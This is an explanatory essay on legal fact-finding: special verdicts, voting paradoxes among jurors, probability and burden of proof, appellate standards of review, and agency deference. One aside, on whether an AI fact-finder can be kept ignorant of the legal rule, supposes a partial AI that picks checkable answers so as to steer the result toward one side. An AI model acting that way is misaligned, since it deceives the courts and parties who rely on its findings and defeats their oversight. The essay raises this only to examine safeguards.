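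McKim discusses a 1962 Tennessee case that shows what can happen when jurors know the effect of their answers. A man severely burned by an exploding can of insecticide sued the company that he said had sold it to him. The jury would normally have had to decide whether the company sold the can, whether it was negligent, whether the man was careless himself, and how much he should get. The trial judge asked only about the sale. He told the jurors that an answer for the company would clear it, and that an answer for the man would mean more questions. The jurors, who had already served three days beyond their term and were an hour past the normal time to go home, found for the company.

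The Tennessee Supreme Court reversed, partly because the judge had disclosed the effect of the answer. The jurors may have honestly believed that someone else sold the can, but they also had an obvious reason to want that answer, unrelated to the insecticide or to sympathy for either side.

Keeping jurors ignorant of the legal effect of their answers works only if they can't guess it. In the driver's case, they would easily guess that a finding of 38 mph in a 30 zone counts against the driver. Frank admitted that jurors in simple cases would still see which answers produced the result they wanted, and the limited experimental evidence supports him. Nepveu describes a mock civil trial in which special verdicts made no difference to who won. The researchers suggested that the effect of each answer had been obvious, so the jurors' overall impressions of the parties shaped their answers. Jurors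 with the special verdict form understood the burden of proof better than the others, but were no better at applying it to sets of facts.

Actual jurors seem to like the forms. In a survey of civil and criminal jurors that Nepveu also reports, those who had used special verdict forms felt better informed and more confident that they had understood the judge's instructions. They rated the forms as the most helpful aid for handling large amounts of information. These ratings count in the forms' favor, especially for long trials, but people can feel they understood an instruction when they didn't. Judges also choose which cases get the forms, so the two groups of jurors may have sat through quite different trials. Nepveu found only a few studies of special verdicts and called the data scarce.

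An AI fact-finder would probably be harder to keep ignorant of the legal rule than a jury, because a system that can read a case file can also work out the likely rule from the questions. If the system favored one side, written questions would make it commit to particular statements that people could check, but it could still choose those statements to produce a result for that side.

### What happened in Texas

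Texas used written questions on a larger scale than almost any other jurisdiction. Special verdicts were rare there until 1913, when the legislature required judges to use them if a party asked. By 1940, according to Lipscomb, juries returned them in nearly every civil trial.

The statute called for separate questions on separate issues, and the Texas Supreme Court enforced this strictly from the 1920s. Suppose the pedestrian accused the driver of speeding, failing to look out, braking late, failing to swerve and failing to sound his horn. For each accusation, a judge might ask the jury whether the driver did it, whether it was negligent, and whether it caused the accident, which makes 15 questions. If the driver made four accusations against the pedestrian, the total would reach 27, not counting any questions about damages.

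Each additional question gave the jury another chance to contradict itself and the losing side another possible ground of appeal. A jury might find that a driver kept a proper lookout, and then that he was negligent in braking late because he had not been watching the road. Lipscomb thought the Texas practice approached "theoretical perfection" but often led to confusion. Justice Lattimore, a Texas appellate judge, had complained in 1932 that the courts were multiplying the issues until it took "a Philadelphia lawyer on the jury" to return a satisfactory verdict.

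North Carolina avoided much of this by putting only a few questions to the jury. These were usually fixed before the witnesses testified, and a single question could combine negligence and injury. Lipscomb cites a claim by Leon Green, a law school dean, that this practice allowed a very small number of judges to handle the lawsuits of a large state. Lipscomb also points out that it differed greatly from the usual idea of a special verdict.

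Texas eventually moved in the same direction. In 1973 the state amended Rule 277 to let judges ask broad questions that combined several issues, and from 1988 the rule required broad questions "whenever feasible". The result is closer to a general verdict than to the 27 questions. A Texas jury can now decide in one answer whether the driver's negligence caused the accident, without saying whether he was speeding or failed to look, so jurors who disagree about what he did wrong can still agree on that answer.

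The old difficulty with general verdicts returned in *Crown Life Insurance Co. v. Casteel* (2000). An insurance agent sued the company whose policies he had sold, and the jury gave a single answer to a question that contained thirteen grounds for holding the company liable. Some grounds were available only to consumers, and the agent wasn't one. The Texas Supreme Court could not tell whether the jury had relied on a valid ground or an invalid one, so it ordered a new trial. It advised judges to put a legal theory in a separate question if they were unsure whether it was valid.

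The Texas experience is decent evidence that written questions can become too narrow to be useful, but some of the trouble may have come from the state's negligence law. Until Texas changed that law in 1973, a pedestrian who was even slightly careless could lose the whole claim, so defendants had a strong reason to ask for question after question about the injured person's conduct. Still, *Casteel* suggests a reasonable place to divide the issues. Separate answers are most useful where a higher court might later reject one of the legal theories, because the rest of the verdict can then stand. They are less useful where they only force jurors to agree on each detail of how someone drove badly.

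### Criminal trials

The arguments for special verdicts are much less accepted in criminal cases, where a jury may acquit against the law and the evidence. The leading decision is *United States v. Spock*. The pediatrician Benjamin Spock and four other opponents of the Vietnam War stood trial for conspiring to help young men resist the draft. The trial judge asked the jury for a general verdict and, on his own initiative, added ten yes-or-no questions.

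The first question was whether the defendants had "unlawfully, knowingly and wilfully" conspired to counsel men to refuse military service. The next two replaced "counsel" with "aid" and "abet". The judge then repeated all three for each of two military draft documents, and finished with a question about interfering with the administration of the draft. The questions followed the wording of the charge, so they contained plenty of law. The jury convicted four of the five men.

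The First Circuit (1969), the federal appeals court in Boston, threw out the verdicts. It said that the easiest way to reach a guilty verdict, and perhaps to force one, is "to approach it step by step". A juror who wants to acquit may feel that each question requires an answer against the defendant, and so end up voting for a conviction he would have resisted if asked only about guilt. The judge had told the jurors to answer the questions only after finding someone guilty. But he had also told them that the questions would help them understand the issues, and the appeals court thought a doubtful jury would naturally start with the questions.

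The government could reply that if every step is correct, the conclusion should be correct too. The First Circuit accepted this for civil cases. So had Learned Hand, who sat with Frank in *Skidmore* and wanted civil verdicts to be "based upon law". But in a criminal case, the jury acts as the conscience of the community and may consider "more than logic". Two of the convicted men got a new trial because of the questions. Spock and another defendant went free because the evidence against them was too weak.

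The argument depends on the view that a juror's reluctance to convict deserves protection even when he can't connect it to any element of the crime. Supporters of jury nullification will agree, but others could point out that a list of questions may also help a defendant by making jurors notice that the prosecution never proved one of the elements.

Later courts have treated *Spock* as a warning more than a ban. In *Heald v. Mullaney*, the First Circuit itself held that special questions had not made a Maine criminal trial fundamentally unfair. *United States v. Desmond* (Weis, 1982), another federal appeals decision, upheld a conviction despite such questions but repeated that courts do not favor them. Nepveu found that criminal juries regularly answer questions alongside a general verdict, particularly about facts that affect the sentence, such as the amount of a drug or whether the defendant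 used a gun. Since *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), a jury must normally find any fact that raises the maximum sentence, apart from an earlier conviction. But criminal juries almost never state the facts and leave the judge to decide guilt, as the jury did at Exeter.

The preference for one undivided decision can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In *United States v. Robert Manning*, Bress (2025) describes a San Francisco trial of two men for killing someone in a shootout to advance their position in a gang. To prove the part about the gang, prosecutors introduced evidence of its other crimes, including an armed robbery and shots fired in the street. The defendants asked that the jury first decide whether they had committed the murder, and hear about the gang's history only if it found that they had, which the trial judge would also have preferred.

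The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Manning* that a judge has no authority to split the elements of a single charge in this way. Judge Bress, writing for the majority, thought an earlier decision about a gun-possession charge had settled the point. Judge Berzon dissented because she thought the majority had read that decision too broadly, and she would have given the men a new trial. In April 2026, the court declined to rehear the case, leaving both men with life sentences.

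## When separate findings and the overall verdict disagree

Asking jurors for separate findings can change who wins a case even if no juror changes their mind. Suppose three jurors decide the driver's case by majority vote. The pedestrian has to prove breach (the driver failed to use reasonable care) and causation (that failure led to her injuries). Juror 1 thinks she has proved both. Juror 2 thinks the driver was careless but would have hit her anyway, because she stepped out too late for anyone to stop. Juror 3 thinks 38 mph was a reasonable speed in that rain, but that a slower car would have missed her.

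| | Breach? | Causation? | Should the driver pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Juror 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Juror 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judge asks only who should win, the driver wins by two votes to one. If the judge asks about breach and causation separately and applies the law to the answers, the pedestrian wins, because each answer has a majority of two to one.

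Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, two American law professors, called this the doctrinal paradox. They were mainly interested in appellate judges, who usually sit in groups and decide by majority. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), they had complained that theories of judging neglected this group work. Their 2004 paper, *The Many as One*, uses the same pattern of votes as the table, with three judges who must decide whether there was a contract and whether the defendant broke it. According to Iuliano's *Jury Voting Paradoxes*, the Italian legal theorist Roberto Vacca had noticed the problem in 1921.

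List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that any method of counting votes will sometimes give the group contradictory answers or leave a question unanswered if it meets three conditions. The method must work for any consistent views the jurors might hold, give each juror equal weight, and settle each question from the jurors' answers to that question alone, using the same rule for every question. A unanimity rule, for example, avoids contradictions but can lead to a hung jury, which has no verdict.

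A court that wants a consistent answer every time must either use a general verdict and go without the jury's answers on breach and causation, or use a special verdict and ignore the jurors' own opinions about who should win.

The paradox also disappears if the jurors' disagreements follow certain patterns. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) describes one such pattern. Roughly, the jurors can be lined up so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all on one side and those who answer no are all on the other. With an odd number of jurors, the majority then always agrees with the juror in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three jurors in the table can't be lined up this way, and a court cannot make jurors disagree in the right pattern.

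### Which jurors have to agree

A unanimous jury cannot produce the paradox, since every juror has to accept every finding. According to Raphael's *The Special Verdict Paradox* (2017), federal civil juries must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise, and about half the states also require unanimity. In many other states, a civil verdict needs only three-quarters or five-sixths of the jurors. Courts there have to decide whether the same jurors must form the majority on every question (the same-juror rule) or whether different jurors can supply the required votes for each answer (the any-majority rule).

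Raphael, a California appellate judge, shows how much the two rules can differ. Suppose nine of twelve votes are enough, the plaintiff has to prove four things, and a different group of three jurors votes no on each. Each finding passes nine to three, so the plaintiff wins under the any-majority rule, even though no juror thinks she has proved her whole case.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania adopted the any-majority rule in *Fritz v. Wright* (Baer, 2006). Gordon Fritz had fallen on a driveway and injured his shoulder. Ten of the twelve jurors had to agree. All twelve found that the defendants had been negligent, that their negligence had helped cause his injury, and that Fritz had been careless too. Ten, all but jurors 4 and 8, thought his carelessness had not contributed to the injury. Ten put his losses at $51,300, while jurors 4 and 9 said $6,300. Each answer had at least ten votes,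 but only nine jurors agreed with all of them.

Justice Baer upheld the award because the parties had a right to have twelve jurors decide every question. If jurors 4 and 8 lost their votes after dissenting, the other ten would have to be unanimous on everything that followed. The two dissenters could still speak, but the others would not need to persuade them. Baer also pointed out that a general verdict would have hidden the disagreement. Justice Saylor dissented. In 1971, Pennsylvania's voters had allowed lawmakers to lower the number of jurors who must agree from twelve to ten, and he saw no sign that the voters had also meant to let those ten disagree about parts of the verdict. He thought a juror who believed the defendant owed nothing might feel more disenfranchised by having to set damages than by not voting on them.

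All twelve jurors in *Fritz* blamed the defendants at least in part. Iuliano, who treats the case as an example of the doctrinal paradox, says a general verdict would have cleared the defendants, but the jurors' answers don't support this. With a general verdict, juror 8 might have held out for a smaller award, and the jury might have compromised on a figure or failed to agree.

The Ohio Supreme Court adopted the same-juror rule for negligence cases in *Hild v. Samaritan Health Partners* (Kennedy, 2024). Scott Boldman had died after an emergency appendectomy, and his estate sued the nurse who gave the anesthesia, among others. Six of the eight jurors had to agree, and six found the nurse negligent. The trial judge let only those six vote on whether her negligence had caused the death, and they found that it had not. Chief Justice Kennedy approved, reasoning that it would be illogical for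 a juror who found no breach to vote on what the breach had caused. The other two jurors could still join the discussion.

Justice Brunner, dissenting, said that breach and causation were separate questions of fact and that the estate was entitled to a full jury on each. She added that logic was "not the North Star" for legal conclusions. The rule probably made little difference in this case. The instructions required at least six votes for an answer, so all six voting jurors must have answered no. Those six votes would also have been enough if all eight jurors had voted, unless the two excluded jurors had persuaded one of the six to switch.

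Kennedy's argument is strongest if the question is "Did the nurse's negligence cause the death?" A juror who thinks the nurse wasn't negligent can't sensibly answer that, but any juror could answer "Would Boldman have lived if the nurse had managed the anesthesia differently?" Juror 3 in the driver's case takes a similar position, and it isn't illogical.

The any-majority rule usually helps plaintiffs, because they have to win on every element while a defendant needs to win on only one. Baer quotes a Missouri court's complaint that if any nine of twelve jurors could decide liability and any nine could decide damages, a plaintiff might win after persuading only six jurors on both issues.

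The rule helped a defendant in *Resch v. Volkswagen of America* (Broussard, 1984), a California case. Nine of twelve jurors found a manufacturing defect in the plaintiff's car, and ten found that the defect had not been a substantial factor in her injuries, but only seven gave both answers. The California Supreme Court let Volkswagen keep its verdict. Chief Justice Bird, adopting a lower court's opinion, dissented because no nine jurors had given the same pair of answers. But ten jurors agreed that Volkswagen should win, and it would be strange to order a new trial because three of them had a different reason.

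Iuliano suggests telling jurors that anyone who answers no to one question must answer no to all the later ones. In the driver's case, juror 3 would then have to vote no on causation, and the pedestrian would no longer have a majority. The vote on the last question would effectively become a vote on the whole claim, so the form would work much like a general verdict that also showed where the pedestrian's case had failed.

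### Two elements at 70 percent

A juror deciding alone can face a related problem. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the driver was careless and a 70 percent chance that his driving caused the injuries. If the two are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change her estimate of the other, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The claim as a whole is then slightly less likely than not, even though each element is more likely than not. On a special verdict form she would answer yes to both questions, and the judge would enter judgment for the pedestrian.

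The philosopher L. J. Cohen made this conjunction problem famous. Tillers traces it to Cohen's 1977 book *The Probable and the Provable* in *My Muddled Musings about L.J. Cohen's Conjunction Paradox* (2010). Cohen argued that if the civil burden of proof is an ordinary mathematical probability, courts must either require a probability far above 50 percent for each element or let plaintiffs win when their whole case is probably false. He rejected both options and concluded that legal proof doesn't follow the ordinary mathematics of probability.

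The gap grows with the number of elements. In one of Iuliano's examples, a juror is 85 percent sure of each of five elements but only 44 percent sure of all five together. Another juror is 55 percent sure of each and about 5 percent sure of the whole claim, yet he votes for the plaintiff on every question on the form. A California appeals court acknowledged in 2016 that this could happen in theory. Raphael notes that usually nobody can tell whether it has happened, because jurors do not report probabilities.

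Many scholars reply that the elements of a claim are rarely independent. In the driver's case, the evidence that he was going 38 mph supports both breach and causation, since he could have stopped in time if he had been going 30. If causation is 90 percent likely once the juror assumes he was careless, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the pedestrian should win.

This reply is right about many cases, but it doesn't work for every verdict form. Suppose jurors reach the causation question only after finding the driver negligent. If they are 70 percent sure he was negligent and, treating his negligence as settled, 70 percent sure it caused the injuries, the chance of both is 0.49. This is true even if the elements are closely related, because the second estimate already takes that relationship into account. They might instead take the causation question to be whether he was negligent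 and his negligence caused the injuries. A yes would then mean that the whole claim was more probable than not, and the problem would disappear. Jurors could easily read the question either way.

Clermont, a law professor, rejects multiplying the probabilities. In *Common Sense on Standards of Proof*, he considers a plaintiff who proves one element to 0.70 and another to 0.60, and defends the ordinary legal result that she wins. He argues in *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2014) that courts should use a logic in which statements can be partly true. There, a combined claim is as strong as its weakest part, so the plaintiff's claim stands at 0.60. This is plausible for carelessness, which comes in degrees, but much less plausible for whether the car was going 38 mph, which is either true or false. If two coins each have a 70 percent chance of landing heads, the chance that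 both do is 49 percent.

Others, notably the evidence scholar Ronald Allen, think that jurors compare whole stories and choose the more plausible one. This is probably closer to how jurors think than multiplying probabilities. If the two elements are independent and each has a probability of 0.7, the pedestrian's story has a probability of 0.49. The driver might say that he was careless but would have hit her anyway, which has a probability of only 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the pedestrian's story is clearly better. But the law doesn't require the driver to choose a story. He is entitled to win if either element is missing, which has a probability of 0.51.

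Multiplying the probabilities would also have odd results. Tillers points out that lawmakers can often choose whether an issue is an element of the plaintiff's claim or a defense that the defendant has to prove. Suppose a claim has four independent elements, each 80 percent likely. The chance of all four is about 41 percent, so the plaintiff would lose. If lawmakers turned one element into a defense, the chance of the remaining three would be about 51 percent, and she would win on the same evidence.

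Cohen's problem therefore seems tolerable when a claim has two closely related elements, but it is more serious when a claim has many unrelated ones. Voting on the whole claim may help. Levmore's *Conjunction and Aggregation* suggests that on a panel of judges, such a vote can partly substitute for multiplying the elements' probabilities, because a claim with two separate weaknesses loses the votes of judges troubled by either one.

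### Choosing how to combine the answers

Anyone who collects findings from several people and combines them by a fixed rule has to choose between these methods, and the findings don't determine which one to use. More testimony about Fritz's driveway would not have settled whether the same ten jurors had to agree. The Pennsylvania and Ohio courts treated the issue as a pure question of law and decided it without deferring to the lower courts.

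The choice also depends on which mistakes are worse. Requiring the same jurors to accept every element protects defendants from paying when too few jurors think they should. Allowing different majorities reduces mistrials but lets more plaintiffs win without proving the whole case to enough jurors. Adding deciders doesn't settle the matter, and it may add little information if they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that a panel of nine AI models supplied only about two independent votes' worth of information.

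Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, argue that neither way of counting is always better and that judges should choose between them openly. When the paradox arises, the judges should discuss factors such as how serious the consequences are and whether the reasons or the outcome matter more, then hold a "metavote" on the method. This is better than letting the layout of a form decide the case by accident. But by then the judges know which method favors which side. In the driver's case, jurors 2 and 3 both think he should win, and they could ensure that by voting to count only the overall verdicts. A court would do better to choose the rule before anyone has voted on the case.

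## Standards of review: how far a higher court defers

If the defendants in *Fritz* had challenged the jury's estimate of Fritz's losses instead of the rule for counting votes, the judges would have asked only whether the evidence could reasonably support the figure. As Simon notes in *Unwarranted Hierarchy* (2024), a deferential standard of review often requires appellate judges to affirm decisions they disagree with.

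### One speed under five standards

Suppose the evidence about the driver's speed conflicts. A bystander estimates about 40 mph, the skid marks suggest between 35 and 40, and the car's data recorder shows 32. A technician testifies that the recorder can read low when wheels lock on a wet road. At 32 mph, the driver would have needed about 146 feet to stop, just within the 150 feet he could see. The fact-finder settles on 38. An appellate judge reads the transcript and thinks the recorder's reading was probably right.

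Under de novo review, she would decide the speed for herself and put it at 32. Appellate judges review questions of law this way, but rarely historical facts.

If a federal trial judge found the speed without a jury, an appellate judge would have to review that finding for clear error. Under Rule 52(a)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, appellate courts may set aside a finding of fact only if it is "clearly erroneous", and they must take into account the trial judge's chance to assess the witnesses. The usual definition comes from *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1948), a price-fixing case against makers of gypsum board. A finding is clearly erroneous if the appellate judges, after considering all the evidence, have a "definite and firm conviction" that it is a mistake, even if some evidence supports it. The Supreme Court had that conviction in *Gypsum*, where the companies'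 witnesses denied acting together but documents from the time contradicted them.

*Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) shows how much disagreement the standard tolerates. The North Carolina city had hired a 24-year-old man instead of Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, to run its recreation program. The trial judge found that the city had rejected her because she was a woman. The appeals court weighed the evidence again and disagreed, but the Supreme Court restored the finding. Justice White wrote that when the evidence permits two views, the trial judge's choice between them cannot be clearly erroneous. In 1988, a federal appeals court in Chicago wrote that to be clearly erroneous, a decision must strike it as wrong with the force of a "five-week-old, unrefrigerated dead fish". The appellate judge in the driver's case would therefore have to leave the 38 mph finding alone, but she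 could overturn it if, say, reliable video showed the car covering a measured distance at 32 mph.

Suppose instead that a licensing agency found the speed after a hearing and suspended the driver. Courts usually review an agency's findings for substantial evidence, which the Supreme Court defined in 1938 as evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate" to support the conclusion (quoted in Goldstein 2026, *The Lost World of Jurisdictional and Constitutional Facts*). The judges must look at the whole record, including the recorder, but the bystander and the skid marks would probably be enough. This standard is in theory more deferential than clear-error review, because a judge can be firmly convinced that a finding is wrong and still accept that a reasonable person could have made it, but the gap is small in practice. In *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999), the Supreme Court said it had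 found no case in which a court admitted that the choice between the two standards would have changed the result.

The Seventh Amendment gives civil juries similar protection by barring federal courts from re-examining facts that a jury has tried, except under common-law rules. A judge can set aside a verdict only if no reasonable jury could have reached it, and must read the evidence in the winner's favor. After a general verdict, an appellate judge asks whether the evidence could support any set of facts that justifies it. Under *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), a convicted defendant can argue that no rational jury could have found every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

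Abuse of discretion is the standard for choices the law leaves to the trial judge, such as whether to let the bystander estimate the car's speed. It can also affect the finding indirectly. Suppose the driver asks for a new trial, arguing that the finding of 38 mph goes against the clear weight of the evidence, and the trial judge refuses. The appellate judge might have granted the request, but she may reverse only if the refusal was outside the range of reasonable choices or rested on a legal mistake.

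### What reversal rates can show

Studies of agency cases don't clearly show that courts overturn more decisions under de novo review than under deferential standards, as one might expect if the standards made a real difference. Richard Pierce, an administrative law scholar, compared earlier studies in 2011 and found that courts upheld agencies in roughly 64 to 71 percent of cases under the substantial-evidence standard and about 66 percent under de novo review. In 2002, Paul Verkuil had found that courts upheld the government in about nine out of ten disputes over access to official records, which they decide de novo, but in only about half of Social Security disability cases, where they review the findings for substantial evidence.

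The standards may still have an effect despite these figures, because lawyers know the standard before they decide whether to appeal. If the driver's lawyer expects the court to defer on speed, he will advise an appeal only when the finding looks absurd, so the factual complaints that reach the court will be unusually strong. A legal complaint can be weaker and still be worth appealing. Officials also know how closely a court will check their work and may take more care when they expect de novo review.

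The types of cases differ too. An official who decides hundreds of disability claims a year probably makes different mistakes from one who withholds a document. One appeal may also raise several issues under different standards, and a count of reversals does not show which issue led to each one. To isolate the effect of the standard, researchers would have to give comparable judges the same appeals under different standards.

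### Why trial courts get the benefit of the doubt

The traditional reason for deferring on facts is that the trial judge or jury saw the witnesses. In *Anderson*, for example, the hiring committee had asked the plaintiff whether her husband would object to her working at night. The only woman on the committee testified that she had made a remark to the man who got the job about his new wife, and the appeals court thought this showed that the committee had treated the two candidates alike. The Supreme Court replied that her tone of voice on the stand, which a transcript would not record, might have made it obvious that the remark was a joke.

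Research on lie detection gives little support to the idea that people can see whether a witness is honest. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies. People correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only watch.

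A better reason to defer to trial judges is that they have spent days or weeks with all the evidence, while appellate judges mostly read the passages that the lawyers have picked out for them. In the English case *Fage v Chobani* (2014), Lord Justice Lewison wrote that a trial judge has the "whole of the sea of evidence", while an appeal court is only "island hopping". The trial judge has this advantage with documents, such as a set of accounts, as much as with live witnesses.

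Deference also saves time and effort. Justice White thought that repeating the trial judge's work on appeal would add very little accuracy and take a great deal of judges' time. He also thought it was too much to make the parties persuade three more judges about the facts when they had already put their effort into persuading one.

He may have underestimated the gain in accuracy. If each of three appellate judges had a 70 percent chance of being right about the driver's speed, and their mistakes were independent, a majority of them would be right about 78 percent of the time. But they would all read the same transcript and hear the same arguments, so they would often make the same mistake. Each might also have less than a 70 percent chance of being right if they knew the evidence less well than the trial judge did.

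Finality is another reason to defer. The pedestrian cannot safely spend her damages while the driver can still reopen the question of his speed. The parties might also pay for a second finding that is different but no more accurate.

A mistaken finding of fact does less damage than a mistaken rule, because only a ruling on the law binds later cases. Without a higher court to settle the law, nearby trial courts might also apply different rules. The other reasons for deference would not justify so much of it without this difference in damage. The difference is the best reason for treating fact and law differently on appeal, because it does not depend on trial judges being especially good at finding facts.

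The Supreme Court of Canada relied on similar reasons in *Housen v Nikolaisen* (2002). Douglas Nikolaisen, who had been drinking, missed a sharp curve on a rural road in Saskatchewan, and the crash left his passenger, Paul Housen, quadriplegic. The trial judge held the local municipality partly responsible because it had not put up a warning sign. The province's court of appeal overturned that decision, but the Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four.

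Canadian appellate courts review questions of law for "correctness", their name for de novo review. They leave a finding of fact alone unless the trial judge made a "palpable and overriding error", meaning a mistake that is plain and that affected the result. American courts reach much the same outcome with two separate rules, since they also disregard errors that made no difference.

The Canadian judges in *Housen* disagreed about inferences. An appellate judge who accepts everything the witnesses said may feel just as able as the trial judge to work out what follows from it. The majority nevertheless refused to review inferences less deferentially than other findings, while the dissenters would have asked whether the findings could reasonably support the inference. Even if nobody disputed the length of the skid marks in the driver's case, the majority's rule would require an appellate court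 to defer to the judge who inferred 38 mph from them. That rule seems right, because most findings contain some inference, and a less deferential standard would encourage losing parties to accept the evidence and attack the reasoning.

### Findings made entirely from documents

The argument about seeing witnesses does not apply when all the evidence is on paper. In *Orvis v. Higgins* (1950), Frank, the federal appeals judge who attacked general verdicts, concluded that appellate judges could disregard a finding that a trial judge had made from written evidence alone, because they could assess that evidence equally well.

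Other courts disagreed, and the Supreme Court rejected Frank's view in *Anderson*. An amendment to Rule 52 settled the point later that year, and the rule now protects findings "based on oral or other evidence". The rule's drafters feared that closer review of findings based on documents would encourage appeals and weaken the parties' respect for trial judges.

Courts therefore still defer to save time and money and to bring cases to an end. These are strong reasons when the record is long. If a trial judge has spent six weeks reading a company's emails, three appellate judges would need about eighteen weeks of reading between them to know the evidence equally well. Frank's approach would also cause disputes because most trials combine documents with testimony, and the two sides would argue about whether the judge had relied on the emails or on the manager who explained them.

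The reasons for deference are weaker when the evidence is a short video. If a camera filmed the driver for the eight seconds before the collision, an appellate judge could quickly watch the recording and would see what the trial judge saw. Rule 52 still requires deference, mainly because one rule for all findings is easier to administer.

An AI fact-finder would usually work from files and recordings, so the case for deferring to it would also have to rest on finality and on saving the time and expense of a second reading. Skipping the second reading is sensible only if the first reader is reliable.

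### Agencies and *Loper Bright*

Many American disputes begin in a government agency. Officials hear evidence, make findings and apply a statute, and the losing side can then usually go to court. The Social Security Administration alone hears over 650,000 cases a year, according to Miller, in *To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026). She calculates that it would take about 6,500 Supreme Courts to handle them, though she concedes that the comparison is simplistic, since the Supreme Court mainly hears appeals. But courts couldn't rehear more than a small share of these cases, which is a very strong argument for deferring to the agency.

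The argument against deference is also stronger here, because the agency may have an interest in the result. In a 1931 speech, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes imagined an unscrupulous official who would say, "Let me find the facts for the people of my country," and care little who laid down the general principles. Eighteenth-century juries used the same power to find facts when they undervalued stolen goods to spare defendants.

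Congress responded in part with the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Act requires agencies that hold formal hearings to follow procedures closer to a court's, including a burden of proof and a ban on private contacts with the official who hears the case. Under Section 706, courts must set aside findings from those hearings if substantial evidence does not support them. Goldstein describes the overall result as a trade in which courts came to review the findings less closely and agencies had to follow stricter procedures in making them.

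The same section tells courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". For forty years, however, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) required them to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), courts must now use their own judgment about what a statute means. They may still give the agency's view some respect, particularly if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute.

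Suppose the agency that suspended the driver can penalize speeding only on a "highway", and he hit the pedestrian on a private road through a housing estate. The agency finds that he was driving at 38 mph and interprets "highway" to include private roads that the public uses. Under *Chevron*, a federal court might have had to accept both conclusions. After *Loper Bright*, it would still defer to the finding about his speed but would decide for itself what "highway" means.

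Chief Justice Roberts noted in the majority opinion that section 706 requires courts to defer to an agency's findings of fact. Miller points out that the Court did not decide whether the Constitution always allows that deference. Some scholars think it does not when an agency takes away someone's liberty or property, and *SEC v. Jarkesy*, decided the same week, restricted which claims agencies may hear. Courts also still defer to an agency on policy choices that Congress has left to it, which the Congressional Research Service thinks may soften the effect of *Loper Bright*.

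Since *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute just because it is reasonable, so an agency has more reason to describe a conclusion as a finding of fact. The next section covers conclusions that combine fact and law.

### Facts on which power or rights depend

English judges were willing to decide some facts again as early as the seventeenth century. In *Terry v. Huntington* (1668), a statute allowed an official to tax "strong wines", and a winemaker said his were only "low wines". The court let him prove this to a jury, because the official had no authority over low wines. A Massachusetts case of 1891 raised the same issue. Health officials could kill horses that had glanders, a contagious disease, and they killed one whose owner said it was healthy. Holmes, then a judge in that state, held that the officials could not make the owner bear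 the loss without a hearing in court.

Goldstein calls these jurisdictional facts, meaning facts that determine whether an official has authority over a case. In the 1920s the Supreme Court developed a parallel rule for constitutional facts, which determine a person's constitutional rights. One of the main cases, *Ng Fung Ho v. White* (1922), involved a fact of both kinds. The immigration authorities had ordered the deportation of people who said they were American citizens. Since the government can deport only noncitizens, the Court held that a judge had to decide whether these people were citizens.

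*Crowell v. Benson* (1932) took this furthest. Joe Knudsen had hurt himself while splicing cable on a river barge near Mobile, Alabama. Letus Crowell, a federal official, found that Knudsen was an employee of Charles Benson, the barge's owner, and ordered Benson to pay compensation. A federal trial judge heard the evidence afresh, found that Knudsen was not an employee, and canceled the award.

Hughes, writing for the Supreme Court, approved. He held that in private disputes like this one a court could accept the agency's ordinary findings, such as how badly Knudsen was hurt, if substantial evidence supported them. A judge had to decide constitutional facts independently but could use the agency's record. However, the judge had to hold a new hearing on two facts, whether Knudsen was Benson's employee and whether the accident happened on navigable water. Under the constitutional law of the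 time, Congress could not make Benson pay this kind of compensation unless both were true.

The argument for *Crowell* is that an agency should not make the final decision on the limits of its own power. An official who wants to help injured workers has a reason to find that they are employees, and if courts deferred to that finding, the employer would get no independent decision on the point.

Justice Brandeis, dissenting, thought that nothing in the Constitution required a second hearing. He reasoned that if Congress could make employers pay in certain circumstances, it could also choose who decided whether those circumstances existed. Felix Frankfurter, then a law professor, complained that employment was no more jurisdictional than any other fact on which liability depended. In the driver's case, for example, if an agency can penalize only people who exceed the speed limit, its power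 over the driver depends on his speed. A court that took *Crowell*'s reasoning that far would have to rehear every speeding case.

Goldstein traces the decline of both doctrines in administrative law through a leading casebook, which had 51 pages on them in 1940 and none in 2011. Franklin Roosevelt appointed justices, including Frankfurter, who trusted agencies more. The Court also gave Congress much wider powers and reduced the constitutional protection for business, so fewer cases depended on a constitutional fact. The justices never overruled *Crowell*, but they mostly ignored requests to extend it.

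Scholars disagree about when the decline began. Simon dates it to *St. Joseph Stock Yards v. United States* (1936), in which the Court recommended a "strong presumption" in favor of an experienced agency's conclusions. Goldstein reads the same case as reaffirming that judges must decide constitutional facts independently. The opinion supports both readings, because the Court required independent judgment but also recommended the presumption, and a judge who applies it will seldom disagree with the agency.

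Goldstein also thinks that the doctrines are less obsolete than some claim. A person who claims to be a citizen can still have a judge decide whether they are one before the government deports them. Several discrimination statutes let people bring their claims to a court that does not have to defer to an agency's findings. A mistake in these cases could deprive someone of their country or a basic civil right, so a second decision is worth the effort.

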